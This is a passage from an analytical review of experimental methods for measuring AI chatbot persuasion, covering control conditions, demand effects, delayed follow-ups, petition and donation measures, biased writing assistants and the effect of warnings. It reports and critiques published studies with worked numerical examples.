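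In the persuader's group, 32.8 percent of people moved toward the midpoint, compared with 9.1 percent in the group whose chatbot kept agreeing with them. The persuader reduced the average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points relative to the comparison, and Walter still found a significant gap a month later. Some of this gap may come from people in the comparison group who would have moderated their views in an open discussion but didn't because the chatbot kept agreeing with them. A third group, with no chatbot or a more open one, would have helped show how many such people there were.

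Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had the opposite problem. They randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76 percent of the items in a political questionnaire, the conservative version on 6 percent and the liberal version on none. Participants used the chatbots to learn about unfamiliar topics, including multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, both of which liberals tend to support.

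On these two topics, the conservative version multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four in both parties, compared with the neutral version. With only about 50 people in each cell, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 2 to 9. The liberal version had no detectable effect in this comparison, even though people had not resisted it, because the neutral version moved both parties about as far in the liberal direction.

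However, the neutral version may not have been slanted. About four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, and someone who has just learned what the Lacey Act does may well decide to support it. Fisher and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not separate the effect of information from the effect of slant. The choice of comparison mattered less in a second task, where participants divided a city's budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5, and both changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

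Chatbots described as "neutral" can therefore behave quite differently. People's views moved even though Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot mostly refused to take sides. Walter's took each user's side, and hardly anyone's views moved.

An experiment can include both a neutral chatbot and a group without AI. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 616 people in the UK, who rated feminism on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Some had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, which either defended one of these two positions or had no assigned stance. It was not instructed to persuade. The comparison group recorded a short statement of their own views. The table gives the reported effects relative to this group, and the effects relative to the chatbot without a stance, calculated by subtraction.

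| Chatbot's position | Compared with recording one's own views | Compared with the chatbot without a stance |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| No assigned stance | −0.37 | 0 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Which position was more persuasive depends on the comparison chosen. Compared with the recording, the pro-feminist chatbot was two and a half times as influential as the chatbot that argued against feminism. Compared with the chatbot without a stance, the one arguing against feminism was slightly more influential. Frantzi and colleagues explain the first result by a leaning in the model, which made it argue better for feminism than against it. That may be right, and such a leaning would also explain why the chatbot without a stance moved people by −0.37.

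The recording is not a perfect control for reflection either. It was short, while the conversations averaged ten minutes, so some of the −0.37 could come from thinking about feminism for longer. People may also have felt more pressure to sound pro-feminist after a friendly conversation about it.

*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which AI-written summaries of history shifted readers' opinions even though the facts were correct and the questions neutral. It is therefore safer to treat a "neutral" chatbot as one more adviser, publish its instructions and measure its effect against a group without AI. Some researchers use the views of citizens who have deliberated together as a reference point. This provides a standard for judging a shift, but it doesn't estimate what a person would otherwise have thought.

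### Equal averages can hide steering

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to spend seven minutes before a group discussion. The 1,173 American participants read a neutral briefing on a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. Some then talked to a chatbot instructed to help them examine their own reasoning without taking sides. Others reflected on much the same questions alone, in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy again, discussed it in a group of three and gave a final rating. The table shows the average size of the changes, regardless of direction.

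| Activity before the discussion | Change after the activity | Change from first to final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection with the chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Reflection alone | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The video gave people no reason to change their minds about the policy, so 0.24 is roughly how much answers vary anyway. Reflection alone added 0.06 to this, and the chatbot added another 0.12. Some of the chatbot's 0.12 may come from web searching, because the chatbot told people who asked factual questions to look up the answers themselves, and more people in its group reported consulting outside sources.

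By the final rating the differences had disappeared. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot does not systematically steer people. They also report that the direction of change did not differ between conditions. But a chatbot could steer everyone and still produce both results, as with these four invented residents, who rate the congestion charge from 1 to 7:

| Resident | First rating | Later rating without the chatbot | Later rating with the chatbot |
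|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, who drives | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben, who does not | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla, who drives | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Dov, who does not | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The chatbot leaves every resident 2 points away from where they would otherwise have been. Yet in both cases the average change is 0, because the opposite shifts cancel. The average size of the change is also the same (1), as is the set of final ratings (2, 4, 4 and 6). A researcher would discover the steering only by separating drivers from non-drivers.

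Nothing in Li and colleagues' results suggests that their chatbot did this. A strong case that it didn't would require comparing the direction of change within subgroups and showing that any remaining differences are small. The ratings taken before the discussion would be better for this, because the final ratings mix the chatbot's influence with that of the other group members. The groups did differ at that earlier point. 30.1 percent of people had changed their rating after the chatbot, compared with 23.0 percent after reflecting alone and 17.4 percent after the video.

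### When the comparison group uses AI too

People in a "no AI" group may have asked a chatbot about the subject before the study, or may do so before the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues ran a survey after the 2024 British election and estimated that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. They also point out that most search engines now offer AI-written summaries, so even a comparison with web search may be partly a comparison with AI.

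Suppose the congestion-charge adviser raises support by 8 points compared with no AI, but a share p of the comparison group consults a similar chatbot on its own. The measured effect is then:

8 × (1 − p)

If a quarter of the comparison group uses the adviser anyway, the experiment finds an effect of 6 points, and if three quarters do, it finds 2. A team that repeated the experiment every year could see the measured effect shrink as the adviser influenced more people. If the comparison group used a chatbot with the opposite slant, the measured effect would grow instead.

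Researchers can partly correct for this by recording who used AI. If everyone in the adviser's group used it and three quarters of the comparison group used something equivalent, then assignment changed the behaviour of only one person in four, and dividing the 2-point difference by 0.25 recovers the 8-point effect. This assumes that assignment affected views only by changing who used AI. The result applies only to people who would not have used AI otherwise, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than the rest. The correction also can't remove the influence of conversations people had before the experiment.

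Participants also influence one another, but Holland's notation Y_t(u) makes a person's response depend only on their own treatment, not on their friends'. Suppose the adviser moves its users by 8 points, and they move their friends in the comparison group by 2. The experiment would then find an effect of 6. But if the whole city had the adviser, people might move 8 points through their own conversations and another 2 through their friends' influence, for a total of 10.

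One way to limit influence between conditions is to randomize whole groups that have little contact with each other. Li and colleagues instead randomized individuals, then formed each discussion group from people in the same condition. This prevents influence between conditions during the discussion, but researchers can't tell how much of a person's change came from their own reflection and how much from better-prepared companions. Li and colleagues suggest mixed groups as a next step.

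Randomizing whole groups requires more participants for the same precision, because people in the same group tend to resemble each other. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent participants. For 20 towns with 1,000 participants each and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about 11, so the 20,000 participants provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

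If no town is free of AI, companies could still randomly give users different versions of a chatbot and measure how far the users' views diverge. This would show how much the chatbot's design affects those views, but it would not detect any slant that all the versions share.

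## Do changed answers reflect changed minds?

A good comparison condition lets researchers attribute a change in people's answers to the adviser. But the answers may have changed more or less than the views behind them, because people can have reasons for their answers that have little to do with what they think. The table lists the main reasons, using the example of the invented residents and their congestion charge.

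| Why the answer moves | Example | Usual error in the measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the researcher (a demand effect) | Ruth guesses that the study is about winning people over to the charge and adds 10 points to be helpful | Too large |
| Signalling loyalty (expressive responding) | Omar now believes that the charge would cut traffic, but his party opposes it, so he answers that it would not | Too small when the adviser argues against the person's side |
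| Looking consistent | Lena has changed her mind but repeats her first rating | Too small |
| Looking open-minded | Piet is unconvinced but concedes 5 points so as not to seem stubborn | Too large |
| Reading the question differently | Ruth first pictured an all-day charge, and after the conversation she pictures a rush-hour one, though her opinion of each is the same | Either |

Random assignment does not remove these influences when the conversation itself creates them. For demand effects, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, split the measured effect into three parts:

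measured effect = true effect + demand in the treated group − demand in the comparison group

If both groups try equally hard to please the researchers in the same direction, demand cancels out when the groups are compared. It doesn't cancel out in the paper's example, a dictator game in which a person decides how much of $10 to give to someone else. A man might privately prefer to give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. When the recipient knows, the man guesses that the researchers hope for generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, he guesses that they hope for selfishness and gives nothing. The researchers would report that the recipient's knowledge raised giving by $5, although demand caused the entire difference.

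Experiments on AI advisers are often lopsided in this way. People who have just heard ten minutes of arguments for a congestion charge can guess what the researchers would like to hear much more easily than people who have chatted about pets. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, where the two chatbots supported opposing candidates, demand effects could have pushed the two groups' answers apart.

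### Telling people the hypothesis

One way to test whether people are just giving the answers researchers want is to make the hoped-for result obvious and see whether the effect grows. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs in online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one design, people chose between two news items and were expected to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Some participants learned nothing about the purpose, some got a hint, and some read exactly what the researchers were testing. In another version, randomly assigned groups read opposite predictions.

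In the first survey, telling people the hypothesis raised the share who could later pick it from a list by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, but the treatment effects did not grow. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many workers are experienced survey takers, the offer raised one treatment effect by 14 points and another by about 5. In samples from a commercial survey company, the offer made no detectable difference.

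A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses this finding alongside Sood's argument that online surveys are very noisy because many participants are inattentive. Mummolo and Peterson also consider inattention a likely reason for their result, since many people failed to identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary surveys, but less so for studies of AI advisers. Someone who has spent eight minutes trading messages with a chatbot that keeps praising Mark Carney has been attentive and almost certainly noticed that it favored him.

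Mummolo and Peterson also estimated how large the problem could be when people guess the purpose without help. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed a treatment effect 6 points larger in the next, a difference that could easily be chance. If it were real and entirely due to demand, with 38 percent of people guessing correctly, the average effect would be inflated by 0.38 × 6, or about 2.3 points. Inflation of that size could account for most of the 2.9-point gap between the chatbots in the United States, but only a small part of the 10-point gap in Canada.

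### Putting bounds on demand

De Quidt and colleagues proposed measuring how far deliberate pressure can push an answer. They tell one random group that they expect people who see these instructions to choose a higher number than they normally would, and tell another group that they expect a lower one. The answer people would give if they weren't trying to please the researchers should lie between the two groups' averages. This assumes that people on the whole comply with such signals rather than defy them, and that the open signal is stronger than any hidden one already in the study.

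To bound a treatment effect, researchers need to use both the upward and downward signals in each condition. Let A⁺ and A⁻ be the average answers with the adviser after the upward and downward signals, and let C⁺ and C⁻ be the same averages in the comparison condition. The true effect then lies between A⁻ − C⁺ and A⁺ − C⁻.

Take the adviser that raised average support for the congestion charge from 50 to 58, and suppose that each signal moves people by 1.6 points:

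| | Told that higher ratings are expected | Told that lower ratings are expected |
|---|---|---|
| With the adviser | 59.6 | 56.4 |
| Comparison condition | 51.6 | 48.4 |

The lower bound is 56.4 − 51.6 = 4.8 points, and the upper bound is 59.6 − 48.4 = 11.2 points. Demand effects might therefore have distorted the measured 8-point difference, but they could not have produced all of it.

The 3.2-point difference between the columns is about 0.13 SD, the average gap that de Quidt and colleagues found in eleven economic tasks when they used this mild wording. When they used a much stronger wording, which began "You will do us a favor if you", the average gap grew to 0.6 SD, which would be 15 points on the congestion-charge scale. The bounds would then run from −7 to 23, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the adviser had raised or lowered support.

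The assumption about compliance looks safe. The *Online Appendix* reports that 180 of 266 people in one dictator game followed the signal to give more, while 7 did the opposite. The assumption about strength is harder to defend for AI advisers. The mild wording is a single sentence about what the researchers expect, and it may reveal less about their wishes than a long conversation with a chatbot that is plainly trying to persuade. If so, the mild wording gives bounds that are too narrow. The strong wording probably gives bounds that are wide enough, but they are useful only for large effects. De Quidt and colleagues found one such effect when they paid some people for performance in a task, and its bounds stayed above zero even with the strong wording.

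Other evidence from economics suggests that experimenter demand rarely overturns a result. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imitated an ill-intentioned researcher by sending strong, opposite signals to the two groups in each of four classic comparisons. They could not eliminate or reverse any of the effects, in the laboratory or on two online platforms. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. These results make it unlikely that large persuasion effects are mostly politeness, but they are less helpful for judging an effect of 2 or 3 points.

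### Paying for accurate answers

Detecting answers given out of party loyalty requires a different test, because people who give them aren't trying to please the researcher. One option is to pay people for correct answers, so that giving their party's answer costs them money when it's wrong. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment by Bullock and colleagues (2015) in which bonuses of about 25 cents halved the gap between partisans' factual beliefs.

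In an adviser experiment, researchers could offer the bonus for correct answers to a random half of the participants in each condition. Suppose the adviser raises opponents' confidence by 3 points without the bonus and by 9 points with it, when they are asked whether the charge will cut traffic. Opponents without the bonus were then probably leaving about 6 points of real change unreported out of loyalty.

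Payment can introduce its own errors, though. It may make people think harder, so that their answers reflect more careful thought as well as more honesty. People may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. Someone who is certain that the moon landing was staged can still predict which answer will earn the bonus, and give it without believing it. Payment also works only for questions with a correct answer, so it can't be used to check whether people really favour the charge.

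### Taking the conspiracy conversations apart

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in earlier experiments that talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Their *Just the Facts* is the most thorough check on that effect. To find out which parts of the procedure were responsible, they changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. A language model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it at least 50. In the standard version, people then had three rounds of conversation with an AI instructed to argue against the theory (GPT-4 in the first experiment, GPT-5.2 in the second) and rated the statement again.

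The table gives the average fall in belief in each condition. The last column adjusts for first ratings, so it differs slightly from simple subtraction. A negative number means belief fell less than in the standard version of the same experiment.

| Condition | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from the standard version (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | |
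| People know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Presented as a debate with the AI | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI instructed to keep its replies short | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| First rating comes before people list their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Rated statement leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
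| AI instructed not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 | |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

Two of the conditions changed the rating procedure. Listing evidence for a theory might itself raise or lower a person's confidence in it, so one group gave their first rating before listing any. Their first ratings were not significantly different from the standard group's (82.5 against 80.5), and their belief fell by about as much. The other condition left the person's evidence out of the statement they rated. Someone whose statement reads "the moon landing was staged because the flag waved" might lower their rating after an explanation of the flag while still believing that the landing was staged. With the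 evidence left out, belief did not fall any less. The effect persisted under both changes, so it is unlikely to come mainly from how people read the statement.

Disclosing the AI's aim is a weaker test for demand effects than it looks. The standard group read beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, while the disclosure group also read that it would try to persuade them that their belief was false. But after three rounds of counterarguments, both groups must have had a fair idea of the AI's aim. If people in both groups softened their answers out of politeness, the two results would look alike. The interval is also wide enough that disclosure could have removed 6 of the 10.9 points.

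The version without facts is better evidence. That AI still aimed to change people's minds and still made clear that it thought the theory was false. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Anyone who simply wanted to give the answer that the AI or the researchers hoped for had almost the same opportunity, yet belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, people who talked about something unrelated dropped by 1.4 points. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 in the standard version. If the pressure to please was equal in both, it explains at most about a quarter of the standard effect. (This borrows the 1.4 points from another sample, so it is only a rough estimate.)

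The result does not rule out that some people changed their answers to look open-minded. Such people need a decent argument before they give way, and the AI without facts gave them few. Someone who wants to seem reasonable might shift their answer by ten points after a well-sourced rebuttal and not at all after a story about someone else's false beliefs, without being convinced by either.

The size of the effect also helps in judging how much of it demand could explain. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 0.88 SD more than the unrelated one did, a larger effect than the average response to de Quidt and colleagues' strong wording. But that SD was small, about 15 points, because the researchers had excluded everyone below 50. With an SD of 25, the same 13-point difference would be about half an SD. Crossing the midpoint is harder to explain as politeness. Among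 people who started above 50, 23.1 percent ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 percent after the unrelated one.

The other comparisons are better evidence of why the AI was persuasive than of whether people answered honestly. The single message produced an estimated 79 percent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on having a conversation. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so warmth, neutrality or length may still have made smaller contributions.

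### Asking again later

If people change their answers only to be polite to the researcher, the change should fade after the conversation ends, so researchers can test for this by asking again later. In a stricter version, they present the follow-up as a separate survey under another name and place the key question among unrelated ones, so that nothing connects it to the adviser. If the effect still appears, it is hard to explain as participants giving the answers they think the researcher wants.

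In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Immediately after these conversations, the AI had moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary survey participants had, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. The researchers recontacted people five to ten months later. In the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect compared with a non-political chat had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3.

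The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that lasted reflect real changes of mind. The other 11 points could be real changes that wore off or concessions that people never meant, and a follow-up cannot show which.

Comparing the AI with the human debaters helps separate persuasion from a wish to please. People did not learn whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and both argued for the same position. A wish to please should therefore have affected both groups to a similar degree, so it would mostly cancel out in the comparison. This makes the AI's lead over the debaters less vulnerable to this bias than its effect compared with a chat about something else. The bias could still contribute to the lead, since people may feel a stronger duty to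 concede to whoever offers more arguments.

### Donations and petitions

People can easily change an answer on a rating scale, so some researchers ask for something that takes money or effort. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

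| Persuader | Extra donation compared with the neutral chat | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. When the researchers offered everyone a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

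Donating costs a person more than moving a slider, but people can still do it to please someone. The researchers provided the money, and the person had just spent ten minutes hearing why the charity deserved it. Giving away part of a windfall is much like playing the dictator game, and in de Quidt and colleagues' data, deliberately signalling that participants should give more raised giving in that game by about half an SD. As with opinions, the 14.7p gap between the AI and the canvassers is a safer measure of persuasion than the full 21.3p, because both groups heard an appeal for the same charity.

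Signing a petition is a different kind of commitment, since the person puts their name to a cause outside the study. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied petition signing with 14,779 UK adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The petitions were real and covered topics such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Signing counted only if people entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organization and pressed a button, and they could stop at any point.

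Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a persuasive AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also donated an average of 8p more of their bonus and made 2.3 more clicks in a dull task that earned money for the organization. The increase in clicks was no longer significant without one petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, rated support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD.

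The AI's effect on attitudes was only weakly related to its effect on signing. If behaviour were simply a more accurate measure of attitudes, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most should also have produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Of those eight, giving people facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A version that could combine all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

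The correlation of 0.05 is based on 15 data points, so its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The correlation of 0.18 is based on only eight, and its interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. These data could easily have missed a moderate link between changing attitudes and changing behaviour, especially as the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a link harder to detect.

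Another comparison strengthens the case for two separate processes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The supporters only needed someone to ask them to sign, or to help them get around to it. If Asha has favoured a congestion charge for years and signs a petition for it after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot has changed what she does but perhaps not what she thinks. Dov, who went from opposing the charge to mildly favouring it, may not care enough to sign.

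Behaviour is therefore a different measure from ratings and no cleaner. It is the better measure for a campaign that wants signatures or a regulator who worries about turnout. But it could mislead a researcher who wants to know whether an adviser changed people's views, and in both directions, since it counts Asha and misses Dov. Asking for both a rating and an action, and reporting the results separately for supporters and opponents, can show which kind of change took place.

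### Opinions written with AI help

Another alternative to rating scales is to have people explain their views in writing. A paragraph contains reasons and doubts that a number leaves out, and it takes more effort to fake, but this only works if people use their own words.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each proposition. An AI then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the person's own text, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

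Readers rated writers' opinions as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points, when they read the AI-assisted version. The writers' views could not explain the difference, because both paragraphs came from the same person in the same session. The distortions were smaller, but still present, when the AI worked from a full paragraph rather than only a rating or a list of reasons.

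Writers edited the AI's paragraph in only 23 percent of cases and preferred it to their own in 63 percent. In more than half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better. Perhaps it sometimes did, since people who struggle to write may sound less sure than they are. But most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, and they did not edit more when warned that it might.

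A researcher comparing essays written before and after people started using an AI writing assistant could therefore find that the later essays were more extreme and more certain, even if no one had changed their mind. Differences between people would also be harder to see in the later essays. Writers who had sounded least confident on their own gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained less than 3. Someone studying whether AI makes opinions more alike might mistake this convergence in prose for agreement.

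The problem can also affect experiments that aren't about writing, because participants can use AI to answer open questions or to write their side of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for this reason, and *Just the Facts* screened out answers that appeared to be AI-written. To test whether writing with AI changes the writer's own view, researchers need ratings given without AI help, both from people who wrote with an assistant and from people who wrote alone.

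## Do people notice that an AI has moved them?

People who notice that a chatbot is pushing them can discount what it says, argue back or stop using it. Researchers therefore often ask participants what they noticed, but "unaware of the influence" can mean several things, and each needs its own question. Ruth, one of the invented residents, might not notice that her chatbot favours the congestion charge, or that it has instructions to win her over. She might not notice that her view has changed, or she might notice the change and attribute it to a newspaper.

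| What the person may not notice | Suitable question | What researchers can check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser leans one way | Did the adviser favour a side, and if so which? | The text of the conversation |
| The adviser is trying to persuade | What do you think the adviser's instructions were? | The instructions |
| Their own view has changed | What rating did you give before the conversation? | The first rating |
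| The adviser caused the change | How would you answer now if you had not talked to the adviser? | Only the average of a comparison group |

A person can get some of these right and others wrong. A chatbot with no instructions to persuade may favour the charge because the evidence supports it. Omar may know that a chatbot is campaigning but wrongly believe that it didn't change his view.

The questions also reveal what the study is about, so they should come after the second rating. Researchers should also put the questions about lean and intent to people who talked to an even-handed adviser. If 30 percent of people report a slant in a slanted chatbot and 25 percent report one in a balanced chatbot, very few people have detected the slant.

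Ratings of how likeable or convincing an adviser is can't replace these questions, because customers can like a salesperson and find the pitch convincing while knowing what the salesperson wants. Teng and colleagues report that people rated their persuading chatbot and their neutral one about equally on both measures, but this doesn't show whether people noticed the persuasion.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

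Much of the evidence on whether people notice an AI's influence comes from studies of writing tools. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group, and bad when it helped the other.

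Afterwards, 45 percent of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant had an effect of 0.22 SD and the critical one 0.19 SD. Participants also answered questions about the assistant:

| Answer | Assistant shared the person's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
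| The assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument | 34% | about 20% |

Most people did not report a slant, even when the assistant disagreed with them. But the question combines balance with reasonableness, and someone can find a one-sided argument reasonable. The suggestions also did not always take the intended side. Independent raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested did so, but only 62 percent of its endings to sentences that people had begun.

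People's general approval of an assistant is a poor measure of whether they notice its skew. Among people whom the assistant contradicted, 30 percent noticed the skew, but only 15 percent said the assistant lacked expertise. So at least half of those who noticed the skew did not say the assistant lacked expertise.

The answers about influence are harder to interpret. Only a minority of participants said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, but that could be accurate, because it may have changed only a minority of opinions. The favourable assistant raised the share of positive answers by 10 percentage points, which could happen if it changed the answers of 10 people in 100. More people may have changed their views, but these figures don't show that participants underestimated the influence.

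Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) again compared people who wrote with a biased assistant to people who wrote alone. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group had GPT-3.5 suggestions that favoured testing, and another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to hide its purpose.

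In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4. The researchers had collected first ratings weeks earlier.

On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

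In the testing experiment, the shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted no suggestions. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is not randomized. But people who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the AI more than average, as they did in the earlier social media experiment. That would make the shift look smaller than it was, so the finding holds up fairly well.

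In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each person's session during the interview, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had fully worked out their own ideas, and then built on it. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for words that writers had accepted directly. Yet writers felt fully in control because they could edit everything. They may well have judged each suggestion sensibly but overlooked that the suggestions determined what they wrote about.

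### Why one warning failed and another worked

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about an AI assistant's bias before they wrote and others just afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in people's views. If the assistant influenced people because they didn't notice its slant, a warning should have helped.

Reed Orchinik and David Rand found the opposite in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a persuasive chatbot about housing or one of fifteen other political questions. A warning reduced the change in their views by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60). It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, also telling people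 which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

The size of the reduction depends on how it is averaged. The 48 percent is an average of the proportional reductions across topics and conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced that by about 2.1 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. However, the 8.4 points probably include some regression to the mean, because the chatbot argued against anyone who started outside the middle of the scale. A warning can't reduce regression to the mean, so it may have reduced the real persuasion by more than a quarter.

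The disagreement may come partly from what people were warned about. Williams-Ceci and colleagues compare their messages to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, in a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. Someone looking for mistakes may find none in a one-sided selection of true facts. Orchinik and Rand's warning instead raised the possibility that the AI had a motive.

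*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party made this fall 23 percent smaller. A stronger version, with details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, made it 28 percent smaller. Both reduced persuasion significantly more than an even-handed note that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.

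These warnings made people resist a correction that most academic economists would endorse. So people can be harder to persuade after a warning without being better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

Warnings that an AI may make errors can also work, at least when people can find the errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Those who had read a warning about its errors were less likely to adopt its bias. They could check each recommendation against the image, but an argument about the death penalty is much harder to check.

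The tasks also differ in how easily people can resist. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more. Someone using autocomplete has nobody to argue with, and the suggestions appear as possible endings to their own sentences. A warning that works by provoking counterarguments may do little for autocomplete users.

Some of the disagreement could also come from the timing of the ratings. Orchinik and Rand's participants gave both ratings in one session, so people who wanted to show they had heeded the warning could repeat their first answer. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants had given their first ratings weeks before, which made this much harder. Part of the reduction Orchinik and Rand measured could therefore be a demand effect.

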